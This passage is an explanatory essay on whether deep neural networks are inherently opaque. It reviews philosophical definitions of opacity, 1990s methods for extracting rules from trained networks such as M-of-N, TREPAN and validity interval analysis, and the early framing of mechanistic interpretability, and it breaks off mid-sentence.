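# Are deep neural networks inherently black boxes? The pre-2020 arguments and what later research on large language models showed

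## What did people mean when they called a neural network a black box?

Deep neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples. Programmers write the learning procedure, which then sets the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the finished program does. These networks recognise images, play Go and, as large language models, write text and code. Before 2020 many researchers in machine learning and philosophy called them black boxes. They meant that nobody could follow how a network gets from its input to its output, and some thought this was inherent in such networks. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concluded that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models simple enough for people to read.

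Since then, researchers have done much work to find out what the parts of trained networks do. Whether their results refute the older arguments depends on what those arguments claimed, and people used "black box" to make several different claims at once.

### How a network computes

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most common one, ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous layer as its inputs. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers.

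Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, uses a toy task that also suits a very small network. Red cylinders and blue boxes should get the answer 1, red boxes and blue cylinders the answer 0. Let x₁ be 1 for a red object and 0 for a blue one, and let x₂ be 1 for a box and 0 for a cylinder. Two hidden neurons are enough:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

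| Object | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cylinder | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue box | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red box | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue cylinder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The weights and biases are the network's parameters. This network has six weights and three biases, and two of the biases are zero. The values that h₁ and h₂ take on a given object are their activations. Both neurons are easy to interpret. h₁ counts how many of the properties "red" and "box" an object has, h₂ is active only when the object has both, and the output uses h₂ to cancel h₁. A single weighted sum could not produce the same outputs. Its constant would have to be 0 to give the blue cylinder 0, and both weights would have to be 1 to give the red cylinder and the blue box 1, so the red box would get 2 instead of 0.

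In practice, training sets the numbers. It starts with random parameters, then runs a small batch of examples through the network, measures the error, computes which direction to change each parameter to reduce that error, and moves each one slightly that way. It repeats the steps after the random start many thousands of times. Training may not arrive at the nine numbers above, because other networks give the same four answers. For example, one such network computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and adds the two, so its first neuron responds only to red cylinders and its second only to blue boxes.

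Large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a long list of numbers. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. It scores the earlier tokens for relevance to the current one and brings over more information from those with higher scores. The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's list separately, using a hidden layer of thousands of neurons much like the two above. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

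### Every number is open to view

Anyone who has a network's weights can print every parameter, and can run the network and print every activation, so "opaque" must mean something other than hidden. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand this code. After training, researchers have a complete description of the network, down to each elementary operation, but still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog.

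Neural networks seemed opaque partly because their internal values have no descriptive names. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in *Deep Learning* (2018) that a programmer labels a variable "last_character_typed", whereas a network's developer can identify a value only by its location, as node i of layer j. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues that the network as a whole is also opaque, because although a computer easily handles all the weights, the formula they make up generally can't be interpreted in terms of the thing it models.

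*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) summarises three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. A company or a state may keep a system secret, the people affected may be unable to read code, or the system may optimise over so many dimensions at once that its workings do not match the scale and style of human reasoning. The remedies differ. Rost (2026) observes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that forced disclosure could remedy the opacity of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, because only trade secrecy keeps it opaque. Publishing every weight of a system would not remove the mismatch with human reasoning.

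Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "black box" for a function that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that its owner keeps secret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) notes that the first kind is opaque to everyone, but the second only to people without access. A function can be secret without being too complicated. Rudin judges from COMPAS's documentation, for example, that it would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. Deep networks, she writes, tend to be the complicated kind "because they are highly recursive", presumably meaning that each layer works on the output of the one before.

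She does not develop the point, which is weak on its own. Søgaard proposes testing any suspected source of opacity by adding it to a small model that people find transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. For nesting, he feeds one threshold function into another. The first returns 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise returns x. The second multiplies that result by 4 and adds 3 if the result is above 15, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A reader can work out that together they return x up to 15, 4x + 3 above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. Nesting becomes hard to follow only when the chain is long, and then the difficulty comes from its length. Søgaard runs the same test on continuous values, nonlinear functions and hidden variables without ready-made meanings. He concludes that, of the properties he considers, only size is enough to prevent experts from saying why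 a model gives an output, a condition he calls inference-opacity. His test relies on judgments about what seems easy to understand, so it supports the conclusion without proving it.

Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers called models interpretable without defining the word, and he offered three definitions of transparency, the opposite of opacity. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for patients with blood pressure above some figure. Algorithmic transparency concerns the learning procedure. One can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, but Lipton knew of no comparable guarantee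 for deep networks.

By these definitions, neural networks are not always the least transparent models. Lipton argues that a long rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact network. Linear models often need heavily processed inputs to compete with deep networks, and they lose decomposability as a result. Their weights can also be misleading. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Lipton adds that people are not transparent in any of the three ways.

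Later authors turned the definitions into a standard classification, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses to sort models. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) arranged the definitions as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That is wrong by Lipton's definitions. Anyone can work through the two-neuron network by hand and assign a meaning to each neuron, but the network is not algorithmically transparent because training can reach at least two different solutions.

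The word "transparent" is also confusing here, because *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) applies it to the same training procedure that Lipton said lacked transparency. The two agree that beginners can write out the procedure and that nobody can tell in advance which parameters it will produce. Søgaard's term "training-opacity" describes a related problem, that we can't say how the data led to a network's final parameters.

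### Five claims

Critics of deep networks made five claims, often without separating them: networks are too complex to follow; their parts have no meaning; no explanation of them is faithful to how they work; there is no single mechanism to find; and people should not use them for high-stakes decisions. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A decision tree with a million branches is too big to follow, although every branch has a meaning, and a parole board might still be wrong to use a network whose parts are all understandable.

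Lillicrap and Kording make the most careful version of the claim that neural networks are too complex to follow. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play it without losing. Nobody has found such a short set of rules for Go. Researchers had not managed to compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below roughly 100,000 parameters, and the compressed versions were no easier to read. Lillicrap and Kording argue that this is because the world is full of particulars, such as everything an adult knows about balloons, that no short rule can generate. If "follow" means holding the entire computation in mind, the claim is true of any large model almost by definition. If it means having a much shorter description that correctly predicts what the network will do, the claim is empirical, and finding such a description would refute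 it. Lillicrap and Kording suggest a demanding standard, an intermediate language in which engineers could write a strong Go player without training one. They thought this might happen one day, but also that researchers might look for a proof that it cannot.

Besold and Uckelman wrote that any claimed match between a deep network's internal representations and human concepts is "either accidental or misleading". The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose term "epistemic opacity" covers processes whose relevant steps people do not or cannot know, made a weaker claim. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), he held that the representations may refer to real aspects of the world, but possibly to ones that humans are not used to and perhaps cannot interpret.

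Both versions of the claim are empirical, but different evidence would count against each. To refute Besold and Uckelman's version, researchers would need to find parts of a network that respond to a nameable property on new inputs, and whose removal damages the behaviour that the name predicts. No number of such findings would refute Humphreys's version, because it claims only that some of the network can't be interpreted. To challenge it, researchers have to measure how much of the network's behaviour the interpretable parts account for.

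Rudin's claim about faithfulness combines a definition with an observation. She defines an explanation as a second model built to reproduce most of the first one's behaviour, and reasons that a perfect copy would make the original unnecessary. Experiments cannot refute that argument, so a critic has to show that a description can leave things out and still be true of the computation. She also observes that existing explanation methods misdescribed the models they were meant to explain. This is an empirical finding about particular tools, and it may not hold for better ones.

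People who deny that there is a single mechanism to find may mean one of two things. The first is that the task and the data do not determine how a network solves the problem. The two solutions to the shapes task show that this is possible. Søgaard notes that real networks with identical starting parameters end up influenced by different training examples when they receive the data in a different order. Researchers can test whether their mechanisms also differ by comparing networks from separate training runs. The second, stronger claim is that even one trained network has several equally good explanations. The shapes example does not support this. If h₂ is set to zero, the network that counts properties outputs 2 for red boxes, while the network with one detector for each kind of object still outputs 0. The stronger claim fails wherever such an intervention, called an ablation, distinguishes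 between two rival explanations.

Rudin's advice on high-stakes decisions is normative, but it relies on her claim that an inherently interpretable model, one restricted in form so that people can follow the model itself, can usually match a black box in accuracy. A high-stakes task on which the best interpretable model did clearly worse would count against that claim, but she wrote that she had not yet found one where a black box was necessary. If one were found, how much accuracy a court or hospital should give up for an interpretable model would be a question of values, which could not be settled by measurement alone.

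### Mechanistic interpretability

Much of the later evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying the inner computations of neural networks and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. Researchers usually compare it to reverse engineering a compiled program, where an engineer works out what each variable is for without the readable source code. They look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, often as directions in the space of its activations. They also look for circuits, which are sets of connected features or neurons that together carry out an identifiable step of the computation. Researchers may only observe the network, for instance by recording which inputs activate a neuron, or they may change part of it and measure what happens to the output.

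Older tools such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction without examining the network's internals. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka class mechanistic interpretability as post hoc too, because it starts with a trained network. Unlike the explanations Rudin attacked, though, a mechanistic explanation has to correctly describe the parts of the network that produce its outputs, not just reproduce those outputs.

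Little of this work existed when people made the classic arguments. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 papers from 2024 but only isolated ones from 2010 to 2022. The counts are low partly because much of the early research appeared on blogs and forums, which such databases leave out.

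## Why did turning trained networks into rules fail to scale in the 1990s?

From the late 1980s, long before mechanistic interpretability had a name, researchers tried to convert trained networks into if-then rules that people could read, an approach called rule extraction. A biologist who can't interpret 3,000 weights can still read a rule such as "if there is a T at this position and an A at that one, a gene starts here". Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, defined the task as producing a description that people can understand and that classifies cases as the network does. If rule extraction had worked for every network, it would have refuted the claim that networks are too complex to follow.

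*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classified the methods by how much they use the network's internal structure. Decompositional methods extract rules for each hidden and output neuron, then combine them. Pedagogical methods derive rules only from the network's outputs for many inputs. Eclectic methods combine elements of both approaches.

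The online overview *Understanding the data* lists four criteria by which researchers judged the rules: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Accuracy is how often the rules are right about new cases. Fidelity is how often they agree with the network, whether or not the network is right. Consistency means that networks from separate training runs yield rules that classify new cases the same way. Researchers usually measured comprehensibility just by counting the rules and the conditions in them.

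### Rules for one neuron at a time

The simplest decompositional procedure is the subset method. It assumes that every neuron is either almost fully on or almost fully off, so a neuron is on whenever the weights of its active inputs add up to more than some threshold. The method searches for combinations of inputs that turn the neuron on regardless of the other inputs, trying single inputs, then pairs, then triples, and so on. Each combination it finds becomes a rule, and the method deletes any rule that a more general one makes redundant.

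Suppose neuron A has a threshold of 1.5 and four inputs. B, C and D have weight 1, and E has weight −1. If B, C and D are all on, the sum is at least 2 whether or not E is on, so "if B, C and D, then A" is a valid rule. A is also on if any two of B, C and D are on and E is off, which gives three more rules. All four are cases of a single rule, that A is on if at least three of the conditions B, C, D and not-E hold. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, use a neuron of this kind to show that listing the rules separately obscures the single rule, which they call an M-of-N rule.

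M-of-N rules save more as the number of inputs grows. A neuron that fires when at least 5 of its 10 inputs are on needs a separate if-then rule for every set of five inputs, which makes 252 rules. None is redundant, because each is the only rule that applies when exactly its five inputs are on. A neuron that needs at least 10 of 20 inputs takes 184,756 rules. In both cases one M-of-N rule is enough. The neuron is simple, and the list is long only because ordinary if-then rules have to list each combination of inputs separately.

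Searching for the rules also takes a lot of computation. With n on-off inputs there are 3ⁿ possible if-then rules, since a rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off, or leave it out. For 20 inputs that is about 3.5 billion. For a single neuron, the signs of the weights reduce this to 2ⁿ, about a million, because an input with a positive weight can only help switch the neuron on (Craven 1996, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*). Most programs therefore limited rule length. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule in their 1988 work on medical diagnosis, and still got more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

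Towell and Shavlik avoided much of this search by starting with a network that was already readable. Their KBANN program turns textbook rules into a network. Each conclusion in the rules gets its own neuron, with large weights on the conditions listed for that conclusion and small weights on everything else. Ordinary training then corrects the weights.

To extract rules, their M-of-N method first groups each neuron's incoming weights by size and replaces every weight with its group's average. It drops groups that can never change whether the neuron is on, and groups whose inputs can be set to zero without making a difference on any training example. It then freezes the weights, retrains the thresholds to compensate for these changes, writes each neuron as a rule, and simplifies the rules into M-of-N form where possible. In one of their examples, a neuron has four inputs with weight 1.1 and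 three with weight 6.1. If the threshold is 11, one input with the larger weight and all four with the smaller weight total only 10.5, while two with the larger weight total 12.2. The rule is therefore "at least two of the three inputs with weight 6.1", and the other four inputs can be ignored.

Towell and Shavlik tested the M-of-N method on two DNA problems. The first was to recognise promoters, the sites where a cell begins to read a gene, in 106 sequences of 57 letters each. The network for this problem had 228 inputs and about 3,000 connections. The second was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of the stretches that a cell cuts out before it makes a protein, in 1,000 sequences of 60 letters each. On new sequences, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks. On the training examples, they gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice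 junctions. Rules from the subset method matched the network 87% and 86% of the time, and there were more than 300 of them for each problem. For a promoter network trained on all the examples, the M-of-N method produced nine rules. Towell and Shavlik admitted that these were "somewhat murky" but found them much clearer than the network.

The fidelity figures overstate how well the rules explain the networks, because the rules mostly reproduced the right answers. When the promoter network was wrong, the rules made the same mistake only 10% of the time, and for the splice-junction network the figure was 31%. The rules would therefore be little help in understanding why a network makes mistakes. The method also requires neurons to keep the meanings the textbook gave them, and a network that starts from random weights has no such meanings.

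Craven later adapted the method to ordinary networks by adding a penalty during training that pushed weights into clusters. One of his test problems was NETtalk, in which the network predicts how to stress each letter of an English word. The rules matched the network's predictions on 91.5% of new cases, but they contained 662 conditions on average.

### Proving rules about the whole network

Sebastian Thrun objected that single neurons in ordinary networks rarely stand for anything clear, so rules about them would be hard to interpret even if correct. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, he therefore looked for rules that connect inputs directly to outputs. His technique, validity interval analysis, proves a rule by assuming it is false and looking for a contradiction.

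A rule in this scheme has the form "if every input lies within these ranges, the answer is yes". The program gives each neuron a range of possible activations, taking the input ranges from the rule and setting the output range to "no". It then narrows the ranges layer by layer. Going forward, it calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron can reach given the previous layer. Going backward, it removes values that the next layer's ranges do not allow. If any range becomes empty, no input that meets the rule's conditions can produce a "no", so the rule is proved. For neuron A above, if B and C are on and E is off, the sum is at least 2. This contradicts the assumption that A is off, which requires a sum of at most 1.5.

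Thrun found rules by starting from a single example and widening its ranges for as long as he could still prove the resulting rule. Every rule found this way is guaranteed to hold for the network, but the method can miss valid rules because it treats the layers separately.

He tried it on a network with five hidden neurons that had learned to calculate the position of a robot arm from the angles of its joints. The rules were to describe which settings were safe and which would drive the arm into the table. Some were strikingly simple. One stated that the arm is safe if the second joint is at most 90.5 degrees and the third at most 27.3 degrees, and this covered 17.1% of all possible settings. But the simple rules soon ran out:

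| Number of rules | Share of settings covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Each rule describes a box, but the boundary between safe and unsafe settings is curved, so no finite number of boxes can match it exactly. Thrun suggested that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that anyone would find compact and accurate rules for arbitrary networks.

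His experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The network had learned to approximate the height of an arm's tip from the lengths of its segments and the angles of its joints. That function can be written in a few lines of trigonometry, but not as a short list of boxes. As with the neuron that counts its inputs, the rules multiplied because the language of the rules did not suit the function, so the number of rules is a bad measure of how complicated a network is.

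### Growing a tree from the network's answers

Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN treats rule extraction as another learning problem. It learns a decision tree from the network's outputs, without looking inside the network. Each case starts at the top of the tree and follows a branch at each test until it reaches an answer.

TREPAN first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's answers. It then chooses a test that separates the different answers well, splits the examples, and repeats the process on each branch. Ordinary tree-learning programs have fewer examples at each level, so they choose the lower tests badly, but TREPAN can generate as many new examples as it needs. It draws each input value at random according to how common the value is in the training data, makes sure the example meets the conditions that lead to the current branch, and runs the network to get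 the answer. In the original experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples for every test.

The program next expands the branch where it expects the largest gain in fidelity. For a point n in the tree, the score is

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the share of all cases that arrive at that point and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which tree and network agree. The tests can be M-of-N conditions. Growth stops when a branch contains almost only one answer or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 tests in the original paper and 31 in Craven's thesis.

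Craven applied TREPAN to six classification problems and measured fidelity on cases that neither the network nor TREPAN had seen:

| Problem | Parameters in the network | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Conditions in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 2,641 | 94.1% | 93.1% | 94.1% | 71 |
| Heart disease | 267 | 84.5% | 83.2% | 96.0% | 24 |
| Stress in English words | 2,342 | 87.2% | 83.9% | 91.0% | 69 |
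| Promoters | 2,277 | 90.6% | 87.4% | 89.1% | 106 |
| Telephone faults | 10,839 | 65.3% | 63.3% | 89.3% | 26 |
| Party of members of Congress | 673 | 92.2% | 91.3% | 96.8% | 30 |

The parameter counts and conditions are averages, and the telephone figures are for groups of twenty networks whose predictions the researchers combined.

On five of the six problems, TREPAN's trees were more accurate than trees that standard programs learned directly from the data, although the difference was not always statistically significant. It is harder to judge how well the trees describe the networks, because any two accurate classifiers agree most of the time. For example, the network classified 90.6% of the promoter sequences correctly, and C4.5, a standard tree-learning program, classified 85.0% correctly without using the network, so the two must have agreed on at least 75.6%. TREPAN's tree agreed with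 the network more often than that minimum, on 89.1% of the sequences, but it still disagreed on 10.9%, which is more than the 9.4% that the network got wrong.

A larger tree can usually match the network more closely, but it is harder to read. TREPAN lets the user choose the tree's size, but Craven thought that for difficult problems there might be no tree both small and faithful. He counted the tests and conditions in each tree rather than checking whether people understood it. The promoter tree has about 12 tests and 106 conditions, which makes it hard to read.

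Zhou (2004) pointed out in *Rule Extraction* that fidelity and accuracy can also conflict. Towell and Shavlik's splice-junction rules, for example, were slightly more accurate than the network, probably because dropping small weights removed some of the accidental patterns it had picked up in training. This helps a biologist who wants to understand DNA, but it makes the rules less useful to an engineer who wants to understand the network, because they leave out part of what it does. Zhou proposed treating these as separate goals, judging rules by accuracy when the aim is to understand the domain and by fidelity when the aim is to understand the network. Rudin later used a similar conflict to argue against explaining black boxes at all.

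The idea of copying a network into a tree came back with deep learning. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017), Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton trained trees to recognise handwritten digits, one of the easiest tasks in image recognition. Each test in their trees computes a weighted sum of all the pixels and sends the image left or right with some probability. A tree trained on the correct labels reached about 94.5% accuracy, and one trained on a network's output probabilities reached 96.8%. The network reached 99.2%, so even the better tree made about four times as many errors.

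### How hard is the problem in the worst case?

Golea (1996), in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*, studied how much computation rule extraction requires. The basic difficulty can be seen with a logic puzzle made of clauses such as "p or q or not r", all of which must be true at once. A network can represent the puzzle with one hidden neuron for each clause, which is on when the clause is true, and an output neuron that is on only when all the hidden neurons are. If the puzzle has no solution, the output never comes on, and the shortest list of rules for switching it on is empty. So a program that could quickly find the shortest complete list for any network could also quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution. That problem is NP-complete, so no program can solve it in time that grows only as a power of the puzzle's size unless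 P = NP.

Checking a single rule is no easier in general. "The output is never on" is a rule, and proving it means proving that the puzzle has no solution. Researchers still work on this problem, for example in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025).

The argument shows that no fast method works for every network, assuming on-off inputs, weights that can take any value, and rules that match the network on every input. A fast method might still work for the networks that training produces, or for rules that only need to be right most of the time.

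Neural networks are not the only models that are hard to analyse computationally. Audemard et al. (2021) studied nine questions about explaining a classifier's answers or verifying its behaviour, and worked out which ones a computer can answer efficiently for different kinds of model. All nine can be answered efficiently for decision trees, but none can for multilayer networks with on-off inputs, decision lists or DNF formulae. A DNF formula is a set of if-then rules that all lead to the same conclusion, so turning a network into rules would not necessarily have made these questions easier to answer. These results are about computation, though, and a person may understand a short list of rules perfectly well.

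### What rule extraction left out

Craven and Shavlik wrote in *Rule Extraction* (1999) that after nearly a decade of active research the technology had "not made as significant of an impact as it should have". They still thought it could have that impact, and that the need for it had grown.

The main technical problem, which Craven described in his thesis, was that rule-extraction methods scaled well only on special kinds of network, and the most widely applicable methods scaled worst. Decompositional methods also produce rules for every neuron, so a larger network gets a longer list of rules even if it has learned nothing more complicated than a small one. Craven designed TREPAN to solve both problems, and it handled all the networks he tried. But its trees were only approximate, and his largest examples were groups of twenty networks with about 11,000 parameters between them.

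The attempt to write short, complete and accurate rules for a whole network therefore failed. It also depended on inputs that were already meaningful. "Has chest pain" and "voted for the budget" are useful conditions in a rule, but the brightness of one pixel is not. A readable account of how a network recognises a car would need intermediate variables such as edges and wheels. TREPAN and validity interval analysis could not supply them, because both methods express everything in terms of the inputs. The subset method treated each neuron as a variable, and the M-of-N method got most of its variables from a textbook.

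Some researchers did study the variables that networks had created during training. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, extracted rules for new features that a network had built. Craven's thesis describes several studies of hidden neurons. In one, Pomerleau and Touretzky moved and turned the road in the camera images given to a network that steered a vehicle, and recorded how each hidden neuron responded. Other researchers looked for patterns across all the hidden neurons at once. Craven also recognized that rules for single neurons might miss what a network had learned, because networks often use many hidden neurons to represent a smaller number of features.

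Early studies of internal representations did not become the main approach. Baron explains in *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* that these studies were specific to their domains, and that researchers turned to rules because they wanted a more general form of knowledge. Rule extraction gave them a common format for medicine, genetics and voting records, but no general method for finding the variables a large network uses and testing whether its output depends on them. Its failure is therefore not evidence that such variables don't exist.

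## Does the argument from epistemic opacity show that networks cannot be understood?

Rule extraction failed for reasons that a different method might avoid, but a philosophical argument, if sound, shows that no method could succeed. The argument starts from definitions that Humphreys (2009) proposed for computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. For example, a long proof is opaque to a student who has not read it, but not essentially opaque, because the student can read it. Humphreys thought most simulations are essentially opaque because they are too fast and complex for any group of people to reproduce or understand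 in practice.

Applied to neural networks, the argument runs as follows:

1. A process is essentially opaque to people if human nature prevents them from knowing all of its epistemically relevant elements.
2. Every arithmetic operation in a deep network is an epistemically relevant element.
3. A large network performs more operations than any person could know.
4. So large networks are essentially opaque to people.
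5. People cannot understand a process that is essentially opaque to them.
6. So people cannot understand large networks.

Premise 1 is a definition, and premise 3 is clearly true. If a network uses each of a billion weights once, a person checking one multiplication per second without a break would need almost 32 years to check a single output. The argument therefore depends on whether every operation is relevant (premise 2) and whether understanding requires knowing everything relevant (premise 5).

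### Do people need to know every element?

Humphreys wrote only that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that this creates a dilemma for the argument, which needs elements that are both relevant and too numerous to know. If the computation is divided into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. If it is divided into whole stages, each is relevant, but there may be few enough to know.

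Beisbart also discusses a version by Durán and Formanek that avoids the dilemma. On their view, a process is opaque if nobody can check by hand that its result is correct, and this does not depend on how one divides the process. The proof of the four-colour theorem is opaque in this sense, since a computer had to check more than 1,000 configurations of a map. But mathematicians can still understand the strategy of the proof, so premise 5 is false on this reading. This version also doesn't address what worries people about neural networks, since they trust the computer to multiply correctly but want to know why these multiplications enable the network to recognise a cat.

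Ordinary science rarely tracks every element of a system. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who said that a record of how every molecule in a glass of water moved would be just "a mountain of computer tape". Nobody could recognise the water's temperature or turbulence in it. Humphreys uses the passage to argue that some simulations need new, higher-level descriptions. It also counts against premise 5, because physicists can explain why water boils without knowing the path of any molecule.

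An artificial network can have a short description too. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a linear network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions. Once researchers know those dimensions, they can work out what all 5,000 neurons are doing from six numbers. A trained language model may have no such summary, but the example shows that a network can have far more elements than anyone needs to know.

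Humphreys allowed that opacity can disappear. He wrote that if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that scientists now have to simulate, the relation between the model and its application would no longer be opaque. The opacity in that case depends on the available mathematics as well as on human nature. Beisbart likewise defines a method as opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its results arise, and better methods can reduce that difficulty.

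### Opaque in what way, and to whom?

Knowing every step of a computation may not be enough to understand it. Humphreys suggested in earlier work that slowing a computation down until a person could examine each step would make it transparent. Creel (2020) replies in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that the examination could take longer than a human lifetime, and that a person who finished it might still not see how the steps combine to produce the result.

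Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm a system carries out.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware and data.

Having one kind of transparency does not guarantee having another. Cosmologists, for example, knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, but found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results, so they had functional transparency without full structural transparency. Telescopes carried by balloons have a problem with run transparency, because cosmic rays can change stored data even when the code is correct.

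Deep networks mainly lack functional transparency, since researchers can trace every step without learning which algorithm the network carries out. Under Creel's distinction, researchers who identify the algorithm in one part of a network have gained some functional transparency, even if they don't understand the rest.

The philosopher Carlos Zednik argues that opacity is relative to the stakeholder, because people in different roles need to know different things. A developer fixing an error may need to know which internal component caused it, while a rejected loan applicant needs to know which facts about her counted against her. Greif similarly notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that "opacity" can refer either to a property of an AI system or to the situation of the people trying to understand it.

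Beisbart objects to making relevance depend on a person's interests, since a process would then not be opaque to anyone who did not care about it. Zednik's account can avoid this problem if relevance depends on what a person's role requires. A judge, for example, needs to know the reasons for a risk score even if she is not curious about them. But hardly any role requires knowing every multiplication in a network, so on this account premise 2 is almost always false.

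### Which property makes a network hard to understand?

Søgaard's test adds one property at a time to a transparent model. He applies it to both inference-opacity, where experts cannot say why a network gives an output, and training-opacity, where they cannot say how the data produced its parameters. A doctor can justify a diagnosis in two corresponding ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour or by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms who turned out to have cancer.

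Søgaard considers five properties. Where simple models have one of them, he asks whether people find those models transparent. One such model is naive Bayes, which weighs the evidence from each input separately, using probabilities calculated directly from the data.

| Property | Example of a model with the property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
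| Size | Naive Bayes with millions of parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | Small naive Bayes model | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Small decision tree | No | No |
| No built-in meaning | Small tree that tests a compound variable | No | No |
| Incremental training | Single-layer network trained on one example after another | No | Yes, if the order of the data affects the result |

His argument about size uses film reviews. A model might classify a 50-word review as positive because its four positive words outweigh its two negative ones, and a reader can follow that. Longer reviews eventually contain more relevant words than anyone can keep in mind. But each probability in the model is still easy to calculate from the data, so size does not make the model training-opaque.

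However, a large model is inference-opaque only if its parameters have no short summary. Suppose a model has a million inputs, each with weight 1, and answers yes when more than half of them are on. Anyone can say why it gives a particular answer. A model's answers about Søgaard's long reviews are harder to explain because different words have different weights.

On built-in meaning, Søgaard compares a hidden neuron to a familiar compound variable. Mass is the product of volume and density, but that doesn't make a decision tree that tests an object's mass any harder to follow. He admits that combinations of many inputs can be hard to interpret, but attributes this to the number of inputs. The comparison works partly because people already know what mass is. If a model tested whether three times a patient's age minus twice their pulse was above 100, a doctor could calculate the answer and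 still have no idea what the formula measured. The model would be transparent in the sense that the doctor could say why it gave its answer, but she would not know what it had learned about patients.

Critics may also object that the properties cause opacity in combination even if they do not cause it separately. Søgaard replies that not all deep networks have all five properties, since some have no nonlinear functions and others use only binary parameters. He adds that online random forests, collections of decision trees that learn from data as it arrives, can be large, incrementally trained and without built-in meanings, yet people usually consider them transparent. This second reply conflicts with his own conclusion that size is enough for inference-opacity. If that conclusion is right, large forests are opaque whatever people usually think, and small forests do not have the full combination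 of properties.

His other, better reply is that he has found no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque, regardless of how it works or how it was trained. This is good evidence about models that compute their output in a few steps. It is weaker evidence about small programs that repeat their steps many times because, as Creel notes, nobody can predict the output of some computations without running them.

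The reply also does not address how quickly opacity grows with size. In naive Bayes, a word contributes the same evidence whatever the other words are, so a user can look up its contribution. In a deep network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others. If a model has 20 on-off inputs that act separately, 20 weights and a constant describe it fully. If every combination of inputs can matter in its own way, a complete description may need a separate entry for each of the 1,048,576 combinations. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to understand.

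Søgaard recommends making networks easier to understand by approximating them with smaller models. The best approximation minimises

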